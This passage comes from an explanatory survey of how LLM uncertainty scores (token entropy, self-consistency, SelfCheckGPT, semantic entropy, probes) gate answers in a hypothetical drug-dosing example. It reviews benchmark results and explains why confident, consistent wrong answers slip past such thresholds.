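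The differences nearly vanish in multiple-choice tests. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) used several scores to decide when Qwen3-4B should answer the science questions of ARC-Challenge. Token entropy gave a selective risk of 7.1% at 85.0% coverage, and sequence NLL gave 7.0% at 84.9%. The paper concludes that the choice among such scores is not critical. This is expected in multiple-choice tests, because choosing an option leaves no wording to vary and no sequence to average, and some of the scores are mathematically identical. The conclusion may not apply to the nurse's question, which has no list of options.

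*I-CALM* (2026) has the model state its confidence in words instead of using token-based scores, partly because wording and length distort those scores. That objection is fair, but stated confidence has done worse than token-based scores in direct comparisons. Its average AUROC was 0.70 in Gabriel and Wang's experiment, and Li and colleagues found it weaker than perplexity on question answering for all four models.

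The model probably contains more information than these scores extract. Shi and colleagues trained a small estimator on statistics of the generated text and the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes its token probabilities. The estimator ranked wrong answers better than token entropy and both NLL scores in all three settings. Li and colleagues also found that one classifier trained on hidden states beat perplexity on question answering for every model. Such methods need labeled examples and full access to the model, so they can't be used with most hosted systems.

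All of these figures come from models far smaller than today's leading systems. A developer would also have to set a new threshold after changing the prompt. In *When to Speak, When to Abstain*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) used entropy to steer a model towards abstaining while it was still writing, and found that the raw values with and without a document in the prompt were not comparable. To correct for this, they measured the entropy of each prompt with placeholders instead of the real question and document, and used that as a baseline.

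### When the provider hides the probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model can read the full probability distribution at every token. Companies that host models over the internet return at most the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. OpenAI's limit was 20 when Moslonka and colleagues wrote in 2025. Twenty is enough in principle. In 180,000 tokens generated by Mistral-Small, which has a vocabulary of 131,072, all the candidates outside the top ten together typically held less than 0.01% of the probability, and for several models the AUROC stopped improving at about eight to ten candidates.

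Newer models can return fewer candidates per token. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) requested five candidates per token from each of their models, including three from OpenAI, but GPT-5.4 returned only one. They rescale the returned probabilities to add up to 1, so a single candidate always has a probability of 1 and an entropy of zero. Their token score for GPT-5.4 therefore measures only the variation in average log-probability across ten or twenty sampled answers, and its AUROC was between 0.56 and 0.81 depending on the dataset.

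The chosen token's own probability is still usable in this situation. If "40" has a probability of 0.8, the model gave some probability to other tokens, but we can't tell whether the alternative was "20", which would change the answer, or just "forty". On a set of finance and law questions, Pawar and colleagues found that using three candidates instead of one raised the AUROC of their token score from 0.62 to 0.72. They suggest that alternatives help most with exact dates, amounts and names, which are the same sort of fact as a dose.

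Token entropy can miss uncertainty in reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before the answer. If the provider returns probabilities only for the final answer, the hidden reasoning may already have produced the 40 mg figure, and the dose token will then have a high probability however uncertain the earlier steps were. Access to probabilities differs between models from the same company, so a developer has to check what a particular model returns before building a gate on it.

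If a provider returns no probabilities, a developer can estimate them by sampling. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, suggest generating several continuations and counting how often each next token appears. This is slow and imprecise. If the true probability of "40" is 0.8, all ten samples in a set of ten would be "40" about 11% of the time, giving an estimated entropy of zero.

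Pesaranghader and Li also describe a cheaper substitute, a *proxy model*. The developer passes the question and the finished answer through a separate open model and records the probabilities it assigns at each token. The resulting entropy measures the proxy's uncertainty, and they warn that it can be misleading if the two models differ in knowledge, style or design. A proxy with no information about the drug might spread its probability evenly over 10, 20, 40 and 80 mg. Its entropy at the dose would be 1.39 nats regardless of whether the hosted model's dose was right or how certain that model had been. A proxy that relied on the retrieved page might assign "40" a probability of 0.99, which would give low entropy even if the hosted model had been uncertain.

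A proxy's score can still be useful as a second opinion, since an answer that another competent model finds improbable may deserve a closer look. A developer has to test whether it is useful on marked answers from the hosted model, because a good AUROC on the proxy's own answers is weak evidence of how well the score will rank another model's mistakes.

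## Agreement across repeated answers

*Self-consistency* is the degree to which a model's answers agree when it is run several times on the same question. This measure of uncertainty needs only the text of the answers, so it works with providers that return no token probabilities.

Checking agreement across repeated answers assumes that facts a model has learned well recur from one sample to the next, while guesses vary. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. A model whose training data often mentions Lionel Messi will nearly always continue "Lionel Messi is a" with "footballer". For "John Smith is a", it spreads its probability over many professions, so repeated runs produce different ones. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calls a wrong answer a *confabulation*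 if it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In the paper's example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gives KRAS G12D.

Disagreement between samples is stronger evidence of an error than agreement is of a correct answer. If two samples give incompatible doses, at least one is wrong, but ten samples that give the same dose could all repeat an error from the training data or the retrieved text.

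Suppose the system asks the model the nurse's question ten times, with the same leaflet page each time. Eight answers are "40 mg", one is "20 mg" and one is "half the usual adult maximum".

### Majority voting

The simplest way to use repeated answers is to count them. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which the model writes out its reasoning and ends with a fixed phrase such as "The answer is 25". The software samples many such solutions at a moderate *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the model departs from its most likely tokens. It then discards the reasoning and returns the most common final answer.

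In one example from Wang and colleagues, the task is to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bicycle trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. When PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, chose the most likely token at every step, it subtracted only the 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that correct lines of reasoning agree on an answer more often than mistaken ones do.

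Voting over 40 samples per question raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the solution's average token probability did not help (74.1%), because the model assigned nearly the same probability to all its solutions. On these problems, agreement therefore provided information that the token probabilities did not.

The obvious score for a gate is the share of samples that agree with the most common answer. Wang and colleagues found that this share was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K. In the nurse's case the share is 0.8, so a gate with a threshold of 0.7 would release "40 mg", but one that required unanimity would block it.

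Voting works only if software can detect when two answers mean the same thing. Software that compares only wording would count "20 mg" and "half the usual adult maximum" as different answers, even if that maximum is 40 mg, and it would almost never match two paragraphs of advice.

### Comparing a long answer sentence by sentence

Manakul and colleagues designed SelfCheckGPT for longer texts. The system generates the main answer, samples further answers to the same prompt, and compares each sentence of the main answer with every sample. A sentence that the samples tend to support gets a score near 0, and one that they contradict gets a score near 1. They tried five ways of making the comparison:

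- BERTScore, a measure of similarity between texts, finds the closest sentence in each sample.
- A question-writing model turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions, and another model answers them from each sample.
- A word count finds the word in the sentence that is rarest across the samples.
- An NLI model estimates the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence.
- A language model receives each sample and says whether it supports the sentence, with "yes" counting as 0 and "no" as 1.

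The language-model version would give the sentence "The maximum is 40 mg a day" a score of 0.2, because two of the ten samples do not support it. The NLI version might give a different result for longer answers, because it ignores the neutral class and divides the probability between contradiction and entailment. A sample that never mentions the dose therefore still affects the score.

To test the method, the researchers had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and checked all 1,908 sentences by hand. About 73% contained an error. For each passage, they then sampled 20 more. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, where random scoring would get a value equal to the share of sentences in the class being detected.

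| Score | Finding inaccurate sentences | Finding accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3's average token log-probability | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3's least likely token | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| SelfCheckGPT, rarest word | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| SelfCheckGPT, language model | 0.93 | 0.67 |

The figures for accurate sentences matter more for gating, because a gate is used to select what to release. On these figures, the best version did considerably better than the token scores but was far from perfect, partly because accurate sentences were so scarce.

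The language-model version also takes a lot of computation. A passage had about eight sentences, so checking it against 20 samples took about 160 calls, plus 20 to generate the samples. Manakul and colleagues suggest that the NLI version is the most practical, since it performs almost as well with a much smaller model.

### Semantic entropy

For short answers to a single question, *semantic entropy* measures how widely the samples spread over different meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and the 2024 study by Farquhar and colleagues developed it further. The calculation samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, adds up the probability of each group and computes the entropy of the result. If P(c) is the probability of group c,

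semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other. A test in only one direction could group a correct dose limit with an incorrect one. For example, "The patient must not take more than 20 mg" entails "The patient must not take more than 40 mg", because anyone who obeys the stricter limit also obeys the looser one. The second statement does not entail the first, so the two-way test puts them in separate groups.

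The software compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing group. If the two entail each other, the answer joins that group. If it matches none, it starts a new one. Checking only the first member assumes that if A means the same as B and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Entailment models' judgments don't always follow this rule, so the order of the answers could affect the groups.

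There are two ways to estimate P(c). The *discrete* version uses the share of samples in each group, so it needs only text. The other adds the probabilities the model gave the answers in each group, then rescales the totals to sum to 1. Suppose the model gives "40 mg" a probability of 0.75, "20 mg" 0.12 and "half the usual adult maximum" 0.02, and the last two are in the same group. Counting each wording once, the group totals are 0.75 and 0.14. These rescale to 0.84 and 0.16, giving an entropy of 0.44 nats. In practice, Farquhar and colleagues replace each answer's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long answers don't count for less. They acknowledge that this has little theoretical justification. The two versions performed about equally well in their tests.

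The discrete version gives these results for the nurse's ten samples, depending on how the software groups them:

| Grouping | Group sizes | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| By exact wording | 8, 1, 1 | 0.64 |
| By meaning | 8, 2 | 0.50 |
| "Half the usual adult maximum" wrongly grouped with "40 mg" | 9, 1 | 0.33 |

A gate releases the candidate if the entropy is at or below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.55, the gate releases "40 mg" if the answers are grouped correctly. It blocks that answer if the two versions of the 20 mg answer are not merged, a mistake that happens to protect the patient. With a threshold of 0.4, the gate blocks "40 mg" if the answers are grouped correctly, but wrongly adding "half the usual adult maximum" to the majority would release it and put the patient at risk.

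Grouping "half the usual adult maximum" with "20 mg" requires knowing that the usual maximum is 40 mg, a figure given in the leaflet. Farquhar and colleagues' prompt for judging entailment contains the question and the two answers, which suits questions asked without documents. A RAG system would need to add the retrieved page.

In one reported case, the software separated compatible answers, the opposite of a false merger. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the software formed two groups and marked a correct answer as a probable confabulation. Whether the difference between the year and the full date matters depends on what the user wants to know.

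Semantic entropy also describes the whole set of samples, not the candidate. If the candidate had been "20 mg", the entropy would still be 0.50, even though only two of the ten samples agree with it. A gate can therefore also require the candidate to belong to the largest group.

### The 2024 study

In a study published in *Nature*, Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and arithmetic. They used 400 test questions for each of the 30 combinations of model and question set. The models answered in one sentence. The researchers withheld the source passages because models that had them made too few errors to study. For each question, they sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1 to compute the entropy, and one at 0.1 to mark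 as right or wrong.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true, with the samples and marked examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's hidden states | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy outperformed ungrouped entropy, which is the clearest evidence that differences in wording had been hiding differences in meaning. Its average score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

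Biographies needed an extra step because one sample might discuss a person's family and another their profession, and that difference isn't evidence of whether either is true. The researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times. To score a claim, the researchers calculated the entropy of these answers together with the original claim, then averaged it over the claim's questions. This score ranked claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether they were true.

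### Later benchmarks

More recent comparisons are much less favourable. Li and colleagues sampled five answers per question and obtained these AUROC values, averaged over their question-answering datasets:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Similarity of wording | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
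| Perplexity of one answer | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Perplexity, which needs no extra samples, did at least as well as every sampling method here. Sampling was more useful in mathematics, where SelfCheckGPT with NLI beat perplexity for three of the four models, reaching 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B. Semantic entropy scored only 0.51 to 0.62 on the same problems. This may be because two long solutions rarely entail each other in full, even when they reach the same result, so almost every sample forms its own group. Semantic entropy scored 0.51 to 0.61 on answers from retrieved documents, the task closest to the nurse's, and SelfCheckGPT with NLI scored 0.61 to 0.71.

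These results don't directly contradict the *Nature* study. Li and colleagues used half as many samples, newer models and a wider range of tasks, including multiple-choice questions and questions with passages. No experiment has tested these differences separately, so it isn't clear which of them lowered the scores.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested four small models, of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, on 150 questions. Agreement between the claims in five samples had an AUROC of 0.638. Semantic entropy reached 0.527, but only after Cherif reversed the score, because the models' wrong answers varied slightly less in meaning than their correct ones. Cherif suggests that small models converge on common misconceptions and phrase correct answers in more varied ways. With five samples, the discrete entropy score can also take only seven values, so it can't rank answers finely.

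The study is too small to support firm conclusions. The models were wrong on 93% of the answers in one set of questions and 2.5% in another, so a pooled AUROC partly measures how well a score separates the sets. The best result for agreement on a single set, 0.932, depends on five wrong answers. Still, a developer who adopted semantic entropy for such a model without testing it could release the worse answers.

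### Changing the question or the model

Random sampling changes only which tokens are drawn. The model, the question and the documents stay the same, so any error they cause is likely to appear in most samples. Rewording the question or asking a different model can expose some of these errors.

A reworded question tests whether the answer depends on phrasing that should not matter. In a RAG system, it matters whether the rewording happens before or after the search. If the system searches again with "dose in renal impairment", it might find section 4.2, and the new answer would then disagree with "40 mg". If it rewords the question but keeps the same page, the model still lacks the limit. Rewording can also change the question's meaning. If the new version drops the word "severe", a different answer would not be evidence of error.

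Different models have different training data and can make different mistakes, so agreement between them can be better evidence than agreement among one model's repeated answers. The benefit shrinks if the models learned the same misconception or rely on the same incomplete page. Disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, and a weak second model would cause the gate to block many correct answers.

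Early work offers little direct evidence on these alternatives. Wang and colleagues compared ways of producing varied answers for voting, using LaMDA-137B, another Google model, on GSM8K. A single answer was right 17.1% of the time. Voting over three sets of worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 18.6%, voting over 40 orderings of the same examples to 19.2%, and voting over 40 random samples to 27.7%. Voting across different models was also much less accurate than voting over repeated samples from one model. But these experiments did not vary the question itself. They also measured only the accuracy of the winning answer, so a source of variation that adds little to a vote could still be good at revealing errors.

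Comparisons between models should use the meaning of their answers rather than their token probabilities. When Manakul and colleagues scored GPT-3's passages using the probabilities of a different model, LLaMA-30B, the scores' correlation with human ratings was at best 0.36, compared with 0.78 for SelfCheckGPT.

### The cost of sampling

Generating ten samples takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one, though it need not take ten times as long if they run in parallel. Grouping the answers by meaning then adds 45 comparisons if all ten differ, each with up to two entailment checks.

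With few samples, agreement depends heavily on chance. If the model gives "40 mg" with a probability of 0.8, five samples will all agree on it 33% of the time, and twenty samples 1% of the time. But taking more samples also makes a unanimity rule reject correct answers more often. A correct answer with a probability of 0.95 is unanimous in ten samples only 60% of the time, and in twenty only 36%.

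The gains from extra samples usually diminish quickly. Wang and colleagues recommend starting with five or ten samples, which gave most of the improvement in their experiments. When SelfCheckGPT used a language model, cutting the number of samples from 20 to 4 lowered its correlation with human ratings of whole passages only from 0.78 to 0.76.

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, reduce the number of samples needed by estimating semantic entropy more accurately. The discrete version treats each meaning's share of the samples as its exact probability, so the estimate from a single sample is always zero. Their Bayesian method starts with a range of possible distributions over meanings and narrows it as samples arrive. In its basic form, it adds a small constant α to the count of each meaning and computes the expected entropy. With two possible meanings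 and α = 1, the estimate is 0.50 nats after one sample and 0.25 after ten identical samples, and it keeps falling with further identical samples but never reaches zero.

The full method also uses the probabilities of the sampled answers. If the model gave the exact text "40 mg" a probability of 0.97, the meaning "40 mg" must have a probability of at least 0.97, because other wordings can only add to it. With two possible meanings, this one sample is enough to show that the entropy is no more than 0.13. The number of possible meanings is normally unknown, so the method estimates it from a small set of training questions. It keeps sampling until the variance of its entropy estimate falls below a chosen level, so harder questions get more samples.

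Ciosek and colleagues matched the AUROC of the earlier estimators with 41% fewer samples on average, about six instead of ten. This reduction depends on access to answer probabilities, which some providers withhold.

*Semantic entropy probes* need no repeated sampling once trained. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, sampled ten answers to each training question, computed their semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the model's hidden state at one token. Training requires no reference answers, because the labels come from the model's own samples. A probe can use the hidden state at the end of the answer or at the end of the question. In the second case, it can estimate whether the answers would vary in meaning from a single pass over the question, before the model writes anything.

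Kossen and colleagues found that probes detected wrong answers less well than full sampling, but generalized better to new tasks than classifiers trained directly on correctness. Li and colleagues' results partly conflict with this. On question answering, their probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.73 for Qwen3 14B, well above semantic entropy. For Llama 3.2 3B, both scored 0.66. A probe might outperform the score it was trained to predict because training over many questions averages out the noise in five-sample estimates, or because hidden states contain other signs of error. Probes need access to the model's hidden states, so a developer who uses a hosted model usually has to pay for the samples.

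## Wrong answers that are confident and consistent

Suppose the training data for the nurse's model did not include the lower limit for kidney patients. With only the first page of the leaflet in its input, the model might assign "40" a probability of 0.97 at the point where it gives the dose, for an entropy of 0.13 nats. Ten samples would all give 40 mg about 74% of the time. The answer would pass any ordinary threshold on entropy or agreement, even though the dose is twice the safe limit. This is a *stable error*, a wrong answer that a model gives with high confidence and repeats across samples.

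### Why a threshold cannot catch every error

An argument in three steps explains why stable errors get through:

1. Token entropy, answer probability, self-consistency and semantic entropy all measure how a model spreads its probability over possible answers.
2. A model can concentrate its probability on a false answer as strongly as on a true one.
3. When it does, the two answers get the same score, so any threshold on that score releases both or blocks both.

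Chakrabarti (2026) states the first step mathematically in *Reliability Scales Inversely*: these scores are functions of the model's own output distribution. Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT use a second model to compare meanings, but it checks only whether the samples agree with one another, not whether they match the drug's real limit.

A second hypothetical drug illustrates the other two steps. Its limit is 40 mg for everyone, including kidney patients, and the model again gives "40" a probability of 0.97. The two distributions give no way to tell the right answer from the wrong one. Ten samples might all agree for one drug and not for the other, but only by chance, and the drug with full agreement is as likely to be the one the model gets wrong. A hundred samples would only estimate the same 0.97 more precisely.

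These scores can still be useful on average. Suppose that 80 of 100 candidates are correct and 20 are wrong. Six of the wrong ones are stable errors and tie for the top score with 60 of the correct ones. The other 20 correct answers score lower, and the other 14 wrong answers score lowest of all. The AUROC is 0.81, and blocking the 14 lowest answers cuts selective risk from 20% to 7.0% (6 out of 86). But no threshold does better. Raising it to release only the top 66 answers increases the risk to 9.1%.

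The argument also doesn't show how common stable errors are, or how closely their scores match those of correct answers in practice. It doesn't strictly apply to checks that change the model's input, such as rewording the question or asking the model to judge its own answer, because a new input produces a new distribution. But a falsehood the model learned in training may well persist under the new input.

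### Confident errors on facts a model knows

A model may be confidently wrong even when it has not learned something false. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors on questions that a model can answer correctly. From two sets of factual questions, they kept those that the model got right six times, once using the most likely token at each step and five times with random sampling. They then put each question into a longer prompt. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, are taking a test. Alice asks the questions, and Bob tries his best but only needs to pass.

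The researchers measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were classified as confident. When the researchers used confidence to decide which answers to withhold, every method missed a substantial share of these errors, and sampling missed the most.

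Of the confident errors that either prompt produced, 7% to 36% occurred with both, compared with 2% to 13% for errors picked at random, so the confident errors were not just noise.

Simhi and colleagues used prompts meant to induce errors, so these percentages are not rates for ordinary use. The Alice and Bob prompt raises another doubt because it states that most students get at most three questions out of four right, so a confident wrong answer might be a good prediction of what Bob would write. This objection applies less to the child's request. The models had 7 to 27 billion parameters, and the largest was at least as confident in its errors as a 9-billion-parameter model from the same family.

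### How training can raise confidence in wrong answers

Simhi and colleagues also found that models trained to follow instructions were more confident in their errors than their base models, which have learned only to continue text. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined this difference in five pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered 22,267 factual questions without documents. An answer counted as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The base models gave between 38 and 104 confident wrong answers each. The trained versions gave between 560 and 2,061, which is 10 to 35 times as many.

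Training also made the models more confident when they were right, so these counts overstate the effect on a gate. According to the published figures for Mistral-7B, a gate with a threshold of 0.95 would have released 11% of the base model's answers, and 3.9% of those were wrong. It would have released 25% of the trained model's answers, and a quarter of those were wrong.

Huang and colleagues could follow the change because one version of Llama 3.1 8B has public checkpoints from every stage of its training. The middle columns of this table show shares of all questions, and the last column is calculated from them.

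| Training so far | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Plus imitation of example answers | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| Plus preference training | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Plus rewards for verifiably correct results | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Their explanation centres on preference training. In the common method they analyse, the model receives pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, and learns to make the preferred one relatively more probable. Let Δ be the amount by which training has widened the gap between the two log-probabilities. The training loss is −ln σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function and β is a positive constant. Its slope with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ), which is negative for every finite Δ, so widening the gap lowers the loss however wide it already is. The model can therefore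 lower the loss by becoming more confident even when it has no information about either answer.

To test this, Huang and colleagues capped the gap while training Mistral-7B. After one pass through the training data, the model made only 2.4% fewer confident errors than with the ordinary method. After eight passes, a deliberately prolonged run, it made 35% fewer. Unlimited widening of the gap thus seems to matter mainly in long training runs. In Qwen3-8B the gap did not grow without limit, and in the Llama table the share of wrong answers had already doubled before preference training began.

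The researchers also tested whether the confident errors were stable. They took 1,000 such errors from the trained versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B and sampled ten new answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7. The same wrong answer persisted in 68.4% of cases for Mistral and 72.3% for Qwen, though the preprint is inconsistent about whether a case is an error or a single new sample. The right answer appeared in only about 7% of samples for Mistral and 6% for Qwen. At a temperature of 1, persistence fell to 44% and 50%, but the right answer still appeared just 12% and 11% of the time.

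Next, for each model, they tried to separate 500 confident wrong answers from 500 confident right ones. These are some of the AUROC values:

| Score | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement across ten samples | 0.535 | 0.516 |
| Answer probability | 0.661 | 0.723 |
| Entropy at the final layer | 0.686 | 0.732 |

The three-step argument predicts this near-chance result for agreement, because the researchers chose both sets of answers for being almost certain. The result doesn't measure how well agreement ranks all of a model's answers.

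Entropy did better, probably because it is a finer measure. An answer with a probability of 0.99 comes up ten times out of ten in 90% of trials, and one with a probability of 0.96 does so in 66%, so ten samples barely distinguish the two, whereas entropy reflects the difference directly. Entropy's better result means that the wrong answers were not quite as concentrated as the right ones, so the third step of the argument did not fully hold. The practical gain was still small. Blocking the 20% of confident answers with the highest entropy cut the error rate from 25.4% to 22.3% for Mistral and from 26.2% to 20.7% for Qwen.

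The preprint's exact figures may be unreliable. It reports 1,768 confident errors for Qwen3-8B in one place and 924 in another, for what looks like the same test. It also reports the near-chance AUROC for agreement alongside almost perfect precision and recall (0.981 and 1.000), and one ranking could not produce both. The rise in confident errors is better supported, since it appears in all five pairs of models.

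### When voting reinforces a mistake

Agreement can mislead even when a model is far from certain, because a majority vote amplifies whichever answer is most common. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. A vote over 64 samples would then be right less than 1% of the time. If the two shares were reversed, the vote would almost always be right.

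In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how often voting helps or hurts on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. A vote over 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on a minority of questions were larger than the losses on the rest.

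For a gate, the more important result is the accuracy of answers that most samples agreed on. On 59 questions, at least three quarters of Qwen's samples gave the same answer. That answer was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 28% to 34% for majority answers at lower levels of agreement. A gate with that threshold would have let through answers to 30% of the questions, and nearly half of those answers would have been wrong. At high agreement, Llama's majority answer was right 28.6% of the time, little better than the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

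This is a single-author preprint about two small models. One of them did barely better than guessing on this benchmark, where the wrong options are meant to look plausible. In Sedoc and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6's unanimous answers to the same questions were far more reliable, so agreement is evidently more informative when a model can answer most of the questions.

Bahuguna also measured the chosen option's lead in log-probability over the next most likely option when Qwen wrote its answer. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the median lead was at least 20.4 nats, or odds of hundreds of millions to one. Qwen can therefore answer B in one sample and C in the next, each with near certainty. Bahuguna interprets this to mean that the reasoning has already settled the answer by the time the model writes the letter. Comparing samples can reveal this kind of uncertainty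 even though the final token's probability can't.

Across all questions, the lead exceeded 10 nats in 82% of correct samples and 76% of wrong ones, so it carried a little information about correctness. Among samples of the same question, it did not differ detectably between right and wrong answers. The first version of the paper attributed the failure of both entropy and agreement to confidence not tracking correctness. Bahuguna has since withdrawn that as a general explanation, and now attributes the entropy result to averaging over hundreds of tokens of reasoning and leaves the failure of agreement unexplained.

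### One false claim after another

In a long answer, a false statement becomes part of the text that the model continues. Suppose the model writes, "The kidneys play no part in clearing this drug." It will probably write next that patients with kidney disease don't need a lower dose. If the software samples that second sentence again from the same point, most versions will agree because the claim follows from the first one, and this agreement makes the claim look certain.

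Chakrabarti measured semantic entropy in long answers from four Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Claude, with access to web search, labelled each claim as supported or unsupported. Unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim had 28% to 34% lower semantic entropy than those that began a run. There were about 10,900 of these later claims, compared with 2,858 first claims. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one, and in the largest it was 1.71 times as likely. Difficult topics could explain part of this, but the effect remained in answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims.

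The entropy result compares false claims only with other false claims. True claims late in an answer may also have lower entropy, because the earlier text leaves fewer ways to continue. If entropy falls equally for true and false claims, the score still ranks claims as well as before, but a fixed threshold would release more false ones. The study is also a single-author preprint that relies on AI-generated labels that no human checked.

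Reasoning models review their own claims before answering, but this doesn't necessarily correct their mistakes. In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models questions about internet technical standards. In one group of wrong answers, the model revisited earlier claims 9.3 times on average, compared with 4.4 times for correct answers, and this reflection tended to raise its confidence in false claims. Some detection methods had an AUROC below 0.55. But Lu and colleagues kept only the questions on which repeated answers agreed, so the errors were consistent by design, and checks based on agreement could hardly have caught them.

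The reasoning text did contain a possible warning. It had 37 hedging words, such as "perhaps", in the wrong cases and 17 in the correct ones. Part of that difference arose because the reasoning was longer in the wrong cases, but those cases still had about 60% more hedging words per token. A gate could use this signal only if the provider shows the reasoning.

### Adding information from elsewhere

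The three-step argument covers only scores computed from the output distribution, so it doesn't apply to a gate that uses other information, such as the model's hidden states. Two different states can lead to almost the same output probabilities, and a classifier trained on the states may find a difference that the probabilities don't show. Huang and colleagues trained such classifiers on 2,000 confident right answers and 2,000 confident wrong ones from versions of Mistral-7B. The AUROC was 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the version and the layer.

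This seems to conflict with their own statement that the model's internal representations give no early warning of a confident error. They based that statement on a different test, which converted the state at each layer into token probabilities and found that these changed in similar ways across layers for right and wrong answers. The conversion may discard information that a classifier can use.

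The advantage over other methods may be modest. In *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), classifiers aimed at confident errors on known facts beat existing methods by only 1% to 5%. Those cases are also favourable, because the model has the right answer stored. If it had learned a false dose as firmly as a true one, its hidden states might contain no sign of the error.

A second model helps to the extent that its mistakes fall on different questions. *HACK* reports that Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B differ in which known facts they get wrong. Bahuguna reports a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which two much stronger models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, each answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. About 60% of their errors were largely unchanged when the researchers reworded the question. The two models were also consistently wrong on the same questions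 3.5 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

A second model can still help expose most of the first model's stable errors despite the factor of 3.5. Suppose each model is consistently wrong on 6% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be consistently wrong on 0.36%, and a factor of 3.5 raises that to about 1.3%. The second model would therefore not be consistently wrong on roughly four fifths of the first model's stable errors. On the remaining fifth, the two might still give different wrong answers, which a comparison would detect. This calculation doesn't apply to two models that both rely on the nurse's incomplete page.

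Chakrabarti's experiments suggest why a second model can detect errors that the first model's entropy doesn't reveal. After the first false claim in an answer, the writing model's entropy halved within one token, but its disagreement with a stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. Using that disagreement to adjust the writing model's probabilities cut later false claims by 35% to 74%. This required running the stronger model at every step, and a developer who can do that could have the stronger model answer the question instead. Chakrabarti presents the result as an upper limit on what such a correction could achieve.

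Both Chakrabarti and Bahuguna conclude that catching these errors probably requires information from outside the model. A document can supply it because its content does not depend on the model's confidence. Section 4.2 of the leaflet contradicts "40 mg" whether the model gives that answer a probability of 0.6 or 0.99. But neither author tested retrieved documents, which can mislead a model as well as correct it, particularly when they conflict or leave something out. The leaflet's first page, for example, is also outside evidence, but it made the model confident in the 40 mg answer.

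## Whether the evidence is sufficient to answer the question

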